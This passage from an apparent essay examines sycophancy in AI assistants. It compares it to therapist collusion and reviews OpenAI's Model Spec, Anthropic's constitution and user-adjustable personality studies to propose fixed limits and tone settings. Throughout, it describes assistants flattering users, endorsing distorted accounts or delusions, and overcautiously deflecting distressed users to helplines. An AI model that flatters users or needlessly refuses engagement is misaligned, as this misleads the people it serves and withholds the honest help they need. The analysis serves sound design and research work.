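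The argument is weakest for pretraining, where a model learns from a huge body of text that includes textbooks and research as well as people's distorted accounts. It is strongest for training on people's preferences and for conversations in which the finished assistant has memory and personalisation switched on. Tahseen holds that current methods routinely meet all three conditions at both of these stages. Developers do have safeguards, such as training on written principles and grounding answers in trusted documents, but an assistant can't use a medical reference to check whether a user's husband is really following her.

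Tahseen also sets out where the comparison fails. An AI system has no intentions, no relationship with the patient in the clinical sense, and none of the emotional reactions that can draw a therapist into colluding. The "patient" is millions of unidentified users, and the "clinician" is the people who choose the data and rate the replies, none of whom owes a professional duty to a particular person. The likeness is structural, and Tahseen offers "collusion" as a new description of problems that engineers already know by other names.

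The redescription is useful mainly because it means ignorance is no longer an excuse. A therapist who knew about the brother and the two friends would be colluding by supporting the birthday plan. On Tahseen's account, an assistant that knows nothing about the family still has a problem, because it hasn't checked. It should treat the sister's motives as the user's guess, though it doesn't need to interview her.

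The three conditions identify risky systems better than they identify bad replies, because the same assistant, with the same training and the same inability to check the story, could produce either the agreeing reply or the warm challenge. The definition also misses collusion that involves no false account. One of the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues has anxiety and asks ChatGPT for statistics on illnesses. ChatGPT supplies them without question, and the user's anxiety spirals. The figures may be accurate, but the pattern of asking causes harm, as it does when a husband with OCD asks for reassurance.

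Tahseen mainly proposes that clinicians help decide which replies developers should reward, including when a reply that challenges a distorted account should beat one that affirms it. Tahseen acknowledges that nobody has tested whether this would make assistants safer. A model trained to suspect distortion might also doubt a woman who accurately describes an abusive partner, a mistake clinicians have made too. Tahseen wants outside audits and the involvement of people with experience of mental illness, partly to guard against bad judgement by clinicians.

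### Carl Rogers and the defence of affirmation

Many users don't think an affirming assistant needs fixing. Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.96% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour and 9.46% expressed negative feelings. These figures are too close to rank. They are also too rough to rely on, because the researchers counted emotional words from a list, so a complaint that ChatGPT calls every question "beautiful" could be counted as positive.

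Some defenders appeal to Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who developed person-centred therapy. Rogers thought clients change when a therapist offers them "unconditional positive regard", which means accepting them as people whatever they say or feel. One user called this the essential principle of effective therapy and described ChatGPT as an accessible source of it. Another, who works in mental health, praised GPT-4o for telling people it took courage to seek support.

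Affirmation may help some users. In the large trial that Mick Cooper describes, person-centred therapy did as well as cognitive behavioural therapy at six months, though somewhat worse on depression at twelve. Users on the forum said that affirming replies had helped them to recognise abuse, criticise themselves less and get through a crisis, and a few said the replies had saved their lives. Someone who has heard for years that the abuse was their own fault may need to be told plainly that it was not. Such agreement would be warranted, and so not sycophantic.

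But Rogers asked therapists to accept the person, which doesn't require endorsing the person's beliefs or plans. The mental health worker's examples fit this distinction, since praising someone's courage takes no position on what they should do next, whereas "You're right to cut her off" does. Rogers also wanted therapists to be genuine, and a therapist who thought the plan was unfair but called it right would not be. Appealing to Rogers therefore defends the validating reply much better than the agreeing one.

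The users' testimony doesn't show whether flattery helps people more than honest support would. In one thread, people discussed a woman going through a divorce who valued ChatGPT's support although it only ever flattered her. One user defended the chatbot, saying it had plainly improved her life. It may have, but the user knew her only from an article, and neither of them could say what she would have gained from the same kindness with an occasional hard question. Noshin and colleagues conclude that sycophancy may have therapeutic uses for vulnerable people under professional supervision. But most of the benefits they describe could have come from validation without sycophancy, and the isolated or distressed people they have in mind also have the fewest friends to tell them when the assistant is wrong.

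## Which settings users should control and which limits should stay fixed

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are published rules for how each company's models should behave, including how much of that behaviour users can change. The rules describe what each company is aiming for, and the models don't always follow them.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives each rule a level of authority that determines whether users can change it. Even a hint from the user can override a guideline. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly agreed to some swearing. Only an explicit request can override a user-level rule, and no request can override a root-level rule.

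| Behaviour | Level | Can a user change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and style | Guideline | Yes, even with a hint |
| Being truthful and objective | User | Only by asking explicitly |
| Avoiding sycophancy | User | Only by asking explicitly |
| Being supportive about mental health | User | Only by asking explicitly |
| Not encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania | Root | No |
| Supporting the user's ties to other people | Root | No |
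| Trying to prevent imminent harm | Root | No |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why tone and truthfulness have different levels. Tone can adapt to the conversation, but a model's view of the facts shouldn't drift unnoticed, so a user who wants a different factual stance has to ask for it.

OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) says the new version drops most of the detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences. Users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it expects them to like it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz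 compared the two versions and found the ranking essentially unchanged, but objects that OpenAI removed passages on kindness and loving humanity as if they were only a matter of style.

A user who writes "always take my side" can therefore probably switch off the rule against sycophancy. In the birthday case, the root-level rule about ties to other people might still apply. OpenAI's example is a user who is thinking of cutting off all their friends because they never understand. The approved reply sympathizes, points out that friends who don't understand at first may still care, and suggests telling them. This is much like the warm challenge. The reply marked as a violation says that people let you down and invites the user to rely on the assistant. "You're right to cut her off" is about only one person and doesn't offer the assistant as a replacement, so the rule may not forbid it.

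OpenAI promises that customisation and personalisation in ChatGPT will never override a rule above the guideline level. This presumably refers to the company's own presets, since users can override some of those rules themselves. If so, choosing Friendly from the menu should never make ChatGPT more sycophantic, but a typed instruction may. In OpenAI's tests, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance with the Spec, which means they failed about one test in eight if the score is the percentage passed.

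### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) relies more on the model's judgement than on rules. It says firm rules make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls the few absolute rules "hard constraints" and warns that people can apply rules badly in situations nobody foresaw.

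Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring Claude to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions. A model trained to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help the person might learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about that person's needs.

Under its constitution, Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. It can voice a concern but should then generally help in the way the user wants. It should also consider users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and give weight to the interests of people whose instructions it doesn't follow, such as the birthday user's sister. The constitution doesn't rank her interests against the user's wish for support, so Claude has to weigh the two itself.

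### The Sydney study

Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, studied what people do when they can adjust much more than current products allow. They gave 60 people a chatbot with eight personality sliders, each running from 1 to 5, for traits including decency, engagement, "serviceability" (roughly, helpfulness) and subservience. Each person had three six-turn conversations, about stress before a deadline, a nightmare in which a giant talking sandwich chased them, and leading a difficult team. Participants set all the sliders at the start and could then move one after each turn.

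People used the sliders differently in each conversation. When discussing the nightmare, 63% moved them back and forth in response to the chatbot. When discussing stress, 63% experimented more steadily, often turning traits up. When discussing leadership, the largest group (48%) mostly left their settings alone. This is some evidence that one permanent setting won't suit everything a person uses an assistant for.

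Subservience was among the traits people adjusted most, but it wasn't a dominant trait (one averaging at least 3.5) in any of the profiles that most people ended up with. This suggests that people who can adjust deference separately don't all turn it up to the maximum. However, the researchers invented the situations, so participants had no grievance or plan of their own to defend. Participants also moved the neuroticism and instability sliders a lot, although they considered those traits the least relevant, so some of the adjusting may have been curiosity or confusion.

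Average trust rose from 3.57 before the study to 3.85 after it (95% confidence interval for the rise, 0.15 to 0.40), but the first figure is for trust in AI generally and the second is for trust in this chatbot. Because of this, and because nobody used a version with a fixed personality for comparison, the sliders may have had nothing to do with the increase. More trust would not always be good either, because someone who has made an assistant more subservient has a reason to trust its agreement less.

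### The case for user control

One argument for letting users control these settings is that their lives are their own. OpenAI adds that if it trained models to follow only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone who used them. This concern is serious in family quarrels, because reasonable people disagree about how much to forgive a relative.

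But declining to endorse a plan doesn't take the decision away from the user. The birthday user can still cut off the sister, and the assistant can help write the message. Mowshowitz quotes a similar passage from the new Model Spec, under which the model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email but shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision. To respect autonomy, the assistant has to keep its objection short, because arguing for ten turns before agreeing to draft the message would wear the user down.

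People need different things from an assistant, but the differences are mostly in warmth, directiveness and how much criticism they can use at once. Clients who resist direction, for example, tend to do better with less directive therapists. An assistant can vary all three without changing its view of a plan. Someone who describes abuse and needs to hear that it wasn't their fault doesn't need an agreeable setting either, because the facts they report already justify saying so.

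User control is easiest to defend when people ask for bluntness. Some ChatGPT users have gone to a lot of trouble to get criticism, and refusing them would be patronising. The main evidence against offering the setting is that the students harmed in encounter groups had started out entirely enthusiastic. But those students spent 30 hours in groups where others could attack them, while a blunt paragraph about a cover letter takes a minute to read. Their experience is a reason to stop the blunt criticism when a user becomes distressed, but only a weak reason to withhold the setting.

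### The case against relying on users' choices

When people tried three chatbots, just over half chose the sycophantic one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* argues that companies need to reduce sycophancy in the models as well as help users guard against it. Defenders of user choice could reply that people might choose better if the settings offered understanding separately from agreement, but nobody has tested this.

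Users' choices also affect people outside the conversation. The agreeing reply would give the birthday user some comfort, but the sister might lose a sibling over a mistake. The best counterargument is that friends take each other's side all the time, and that an assistant that has never heard from the sister is badly placed to speak for her. It might end up defending someone who really has been cruel for years. Concern for absent people therefore justifies refusing to invent motives for them, but not taking their side.

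People may also choose a setting when they are well and still have it when they are ill. OpenAI describes a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep and wants to fly to Iceland the next day to "connect the final dots". Someone in that state could easily ask for complete agreement, or have asked for it months earlier.

Most users will never be in this state, and restricting everyone because of a few would be insulting. A limit can instead apply only when a person's messages suggest they are in it, and leave their setting alone the rest of the time. Users can also use their control to guard against their own later decisions. Someone who has had manic episodes could, while well, leave an instruction such as "If I say I haven't slept and I want to spend a lot of money, slow me down."

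### How far the therapy findings transfer

Unlike assistants, therapists assess their clients, agree with them on the goals of therapy, discuss difficult cases with a supervisor, and see the client again the next week. An assistant usually has only what the user has typed, and perhaps some saved memories. Most users aren't patients, and many would be annoyed if they asked about their sister and the assistant responded with therapy.

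Findings about people's immediate reactions to wording probably apply fairly well to chatbots. The laboratory experiments on validation involved strangers and often short exchanges, as many chatbot conversations do. Cheng and colleagues also found that endorsement swayed people about equally whether they thought a person or an AI had written it.

Findings that depend on a relationship transfer much less well to an AI assistant. The Bern therapists usually built trust before confronting a patient, and they could watch the patient's face and repair any damage in the next session. A schema therapist may have seen a client's lifelong habit many times before pointing it out, while an assistant that said the same thing after one message would be guessing.

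The trials of whole treatments are the hardest to apply. The patients in the later trials on delusions had a serious problem and were offered months of therapy. Those trials suggest that careful challenge doesn't have to make delusions worse, but they don't show that someone who wants help with an email would benefit from having their beliefs questioned.

An assistant knows less about a user than a therapist knows about a client, which is a reason to make narrower claims when agreeing with users as well as when challenging them. It can't confirm that the sister doesn't care, and it can't diagnose the user with a fear of rejection. It can safely say "You don't know yet why she missed it," because the user's message shows that. It can't safely say "You push people away," because the message doesn't show that.

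### Possible fixed limits

Askell and colleagues give conditions for preferring firm rules, and those conditions are a useful test of what limits should be fixed. Some of the candidate limits below meet them easily, while others would work better as defaults or user settings.

#### Factual accuracy

If a user who has chosen the warmest tone writes that they have the flu and were lucky to find some old antibiotics, the assistant can be kind, but it should still tell them that antibiotics don't work against flu. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer became less accurate, so a company can't assume that changing an assistant's tone will leave its accuracy unchanged.

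OpenAI says the facts in a reply shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. It also rules out white lies, such as assuring someone who has cheated that their girlfriend will surely forgive them. But it lets users explicitly ask for something other than the truth. That makes sense for fiction and practice debates, where nobody expects the answer to be true, so the fixed limit on falsehoods should cover only sincere questions. If it covered everything, the assistant would interrupt stories with corrections, and it might start treating disputed questions as settled.

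#### Delusions

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. In the approved reply, the assistant acknowledges that the connection feels strong, then asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. This questions the evidence without directly challenging the belief, as the psychologists who worked on delusions in 1973 recommended. If the user is also distressed, the assistant suggests seeing a clinician or talking to someone they trust.

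The case against endorsing delusions rests on clinical opinion, but the harm could be severe, so a fixed limit is reasonable. The main risk of over-correction is that the assistant will mistake true stories for delusions. A woman who says that her ex-husband always knows where she is may have a tracker on her car. If so, an assistant that sent her to a psychiatrist would leave her in danger. The limit should stop the assistant from confirming or embellishing a claim without grounds, but still let it help her look for a tracker rather than decide that she is ill.

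#### Plans to harm others

No setting should let an assistant side with a user who seems about to hurt someone. Suppose a man has told his assistant to take his side, and he writes that his girlfriend humiliated him and that he is going round tonight to make her sorry. The evidence that collusion makes men more violent comes only from interviews and professional opinion, but the limit doesn't need much evidence because the possible harm is grave and the girlfriend has no say in his settings. OpenAI's root-level rules already forbid the model to encourage or help with illegal behaviour.

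Over-correction would mostly affect people who are just angry. Someone who writes "I could kill my brother" may only be upset about a borrowed car. Even when a user writes that they want to shoot someone, OpenAI prefers a reply that suggests talking to a person they trust over one that only refuses. The limit doesn't cover the birthday user's plan, and it shouldn't grow to cover every plan that would hurt somebody, because the assistant would then be vetting break-ups and resignations.

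#### Compulsive reassurance

The man with OCD who drove over a bump now asks an assistant whether he could have hit someone, and by midnight he has asked nine times. A limit on agreeing with him wouldn't help, because the assistant disputes his fear every time.

A fixed limit on repeated answers would be a mistake. The evidence against reassurance is too weak to justify one, and an assistant can't diagnose OCD from repetition. An assistant with such a limit might turn away an elderly woman who forgot she had asked about her pills, or someone whose lump has grown since yesterday. By default, the assistant could mention that it has already answered and ask whether anything has changed. A user being treated for OCD could also agree on a setting with their therapist, so that the assistant answers once and then reminds them of the agreement.

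#### Suicidal crisis

If a user who has asked for brutal honesty writes that they have let everyone down and asks whether people would be better off without them, the assistant should drop the harsh setting at once. This is the clearest case for a fixed limit because a mistake could be fatal, even though nobody could ethically run a trial in which the assistant stayed harsh.

An over-corrected assistant may send everyone who is sad to a helpline, and people may learn not to tell it how they feel. OpenAI marks it as a violation when the model says it isn't a therapist and gives a phone number, or says it is uncomfortable and changes the subject. The approved replies also offer a helpline, but only after responding to what the person said.

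#### Minors

A 14-year-old might set an assistant to always take their side, then ask it whether to stop speaking to their mother. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced extra principles for users aged 13 to 17. The experiments with agreeable and challenging chatbots mostly recruited adults, so they offer almost no direct evidence about how either kind affects teenagers. A stricter limit for teenagers would rest mainly on caution, since they have less experience to compare the assistant's opinion with.

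Companies could sensibly withhold the harshest and most one-sided settings from users under 18 while still giving them frank information. If the mother in this example is violent, the child needs an assistant that takes the report seriously, and advice to talk it over with her could be dangerous. Companies may also mistake some adults for minors, but that would matter little if those adults lost only a few extreme settings.

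#### Contempt

If a novelist asks an assistant to tear a first chapter apart, "The dialogue is wooden and nothing happens until page nine" is a harsh but useful reply. An insult such as "You have no talent" contains no information about the chapter. The addiction trials found no clear benefit from attacking people and some signs of harm, although the treatments were far more intense than a rude reply from an assistant.

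Under OpenAI's rules, the model should generally provide a roast if a user asks for one, because the request has more authority than the rule against abuse. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, a lead author of Claude's constitution, says it is fine to tell people things that are hard to hear, but not in a harsh or mean way.

A roast is a joke the user asked for, and the harshness stops when the joke is over. A standing instruction to be harsh is more dangerous because it also applies to later conversations. If the birthday user had asked for brutality about a CV in May, the same instruction could produce the attack in October. A reasonable limit would allow mockery as a game but forbid contempt when someone sincerely asks for advice. A broader limit might lead the assistant to treat all criticism as unkind and give the novelist compliments instead.

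### Adjustable tone with a fixed stance

In the simplest design, users can set the tone but not the stance. A fixed stance can still change when the user provides new evidence. It just doesn't depend on the setting. The birthday user might get these replies:

- Warmest: "I'm so sorry. It hurts when your own sister forgets you. I don't think one missed birthday is enough reason to cut her off, though, and you don't know yet why she missed it."
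- Bluntest: "No. One missed birthday isn't enough reason, and you don't know why she missed it."

Both replies make the same two points. If the user answers, "Just tell me I'm right," the assistant on the warm setting might say, "I can't, because neither of us knows why she did it. But it's your decision, and I'll help you write to her if you want." If the user then shares a message in which the sister says she stayed away to punish them, the assistant should change its assessment, whichever setting is on.

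This design protects users who only want kindness, and it is relatively easy to test. But the company decides what counts as a fair judgement, and the assistant will sometimes be wrong about a family it knows from a few sentences, so the assistant should keep such judgements modest. A total ban on changing stance would also stop people from getting a one-sided argument to practise against, so the design needs an exception for such requests.

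### Challenge by consent

*Artificial Sweeteners* (Winecoff, 2025) describes a proposal by researchers at Harvard and the University of Montréal for "antagonistic AI", systems that challenge, confront or disagree with users. The proposal draws on therapy, debate and business. The researchers argue that, with the user's consent, such systems could disrupt unhelpful patterns of thought and strengthen people's reasoning. Winecoff distinguishes this from a snarky chatbot, so confrontation here is closer to its meaning in process research than to the old attacks on addicts. Winecoff also warns that people may stop using an assistant that seems constantly argumentative, and wants clinicians and patients to help design any version for people with mental health problems.

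In the birthday case, the assistant could ask for consent by first writing, "That sounds painful. From what you've told me, I wouldn't cut her off yet. Do you want me to push you on this, or would you rather talk about how today went?" If the user chooses to talk about the day, the assistant drops the argument but doesn't endorse the plan. If the user asks to be pushed, the assistant can ask what the sister did on earlier birthdays. If it remembers that the user has also cut off a brother and two friends, it can ask whether the user sees a connection.

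The assistant has to give its short answer before asking for consent, because the user asked a direct question. If it waited for permission to disagree, it would be dodging the question, and people who never gave permission would hear only agreement. Consent makes more sense for deeper questions about someone's motives and habits. Some of the Bern therapists similarly offered a confrontation as a proposal that the patient could turn down.

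Under this design, the people who most need a challenge may be the least likely to accept one. Repeated requests for permission would also become irritating. A company could compare this design with a fixed stance by randomly assigning users to one or the other, then asking them months later whether they regretted what they did. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

### Settings that vary by task or expire

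A third design would limit where and for how long a setting applies. Someone may want blunt comments on code and gentle ones about a divorce, and the Sydney participants adjusted the chatbot differently for different conversations. The new Model Spec already discourages models from treating a request made in one context as lasting unless the user says it is, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Preferences the model has inferred also can't override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority.

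Writing and advice tasks can overlap. "Help me write a text telling my sister I'm done with her" is a writing task, but it contains the same plan as the original birthday message. An assistant that applied its writing settings might polish the text without comment, and one that applied its advice settings might lecture a user who made up their mind years ago. The assistant could instead write the text and add one sentence: "You might want to ask why she missed it before you send this."

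Expiry dates would stop an old instruction from shaping a conversation the user never had in mind when writing it. They would also annoy people who always want plain answers and would have to keep asking for them. A company could avoid most of this annoyance by letting tone settings last until the user changes them, while "take my side" and "be brutal" expire at the end of the conversation.
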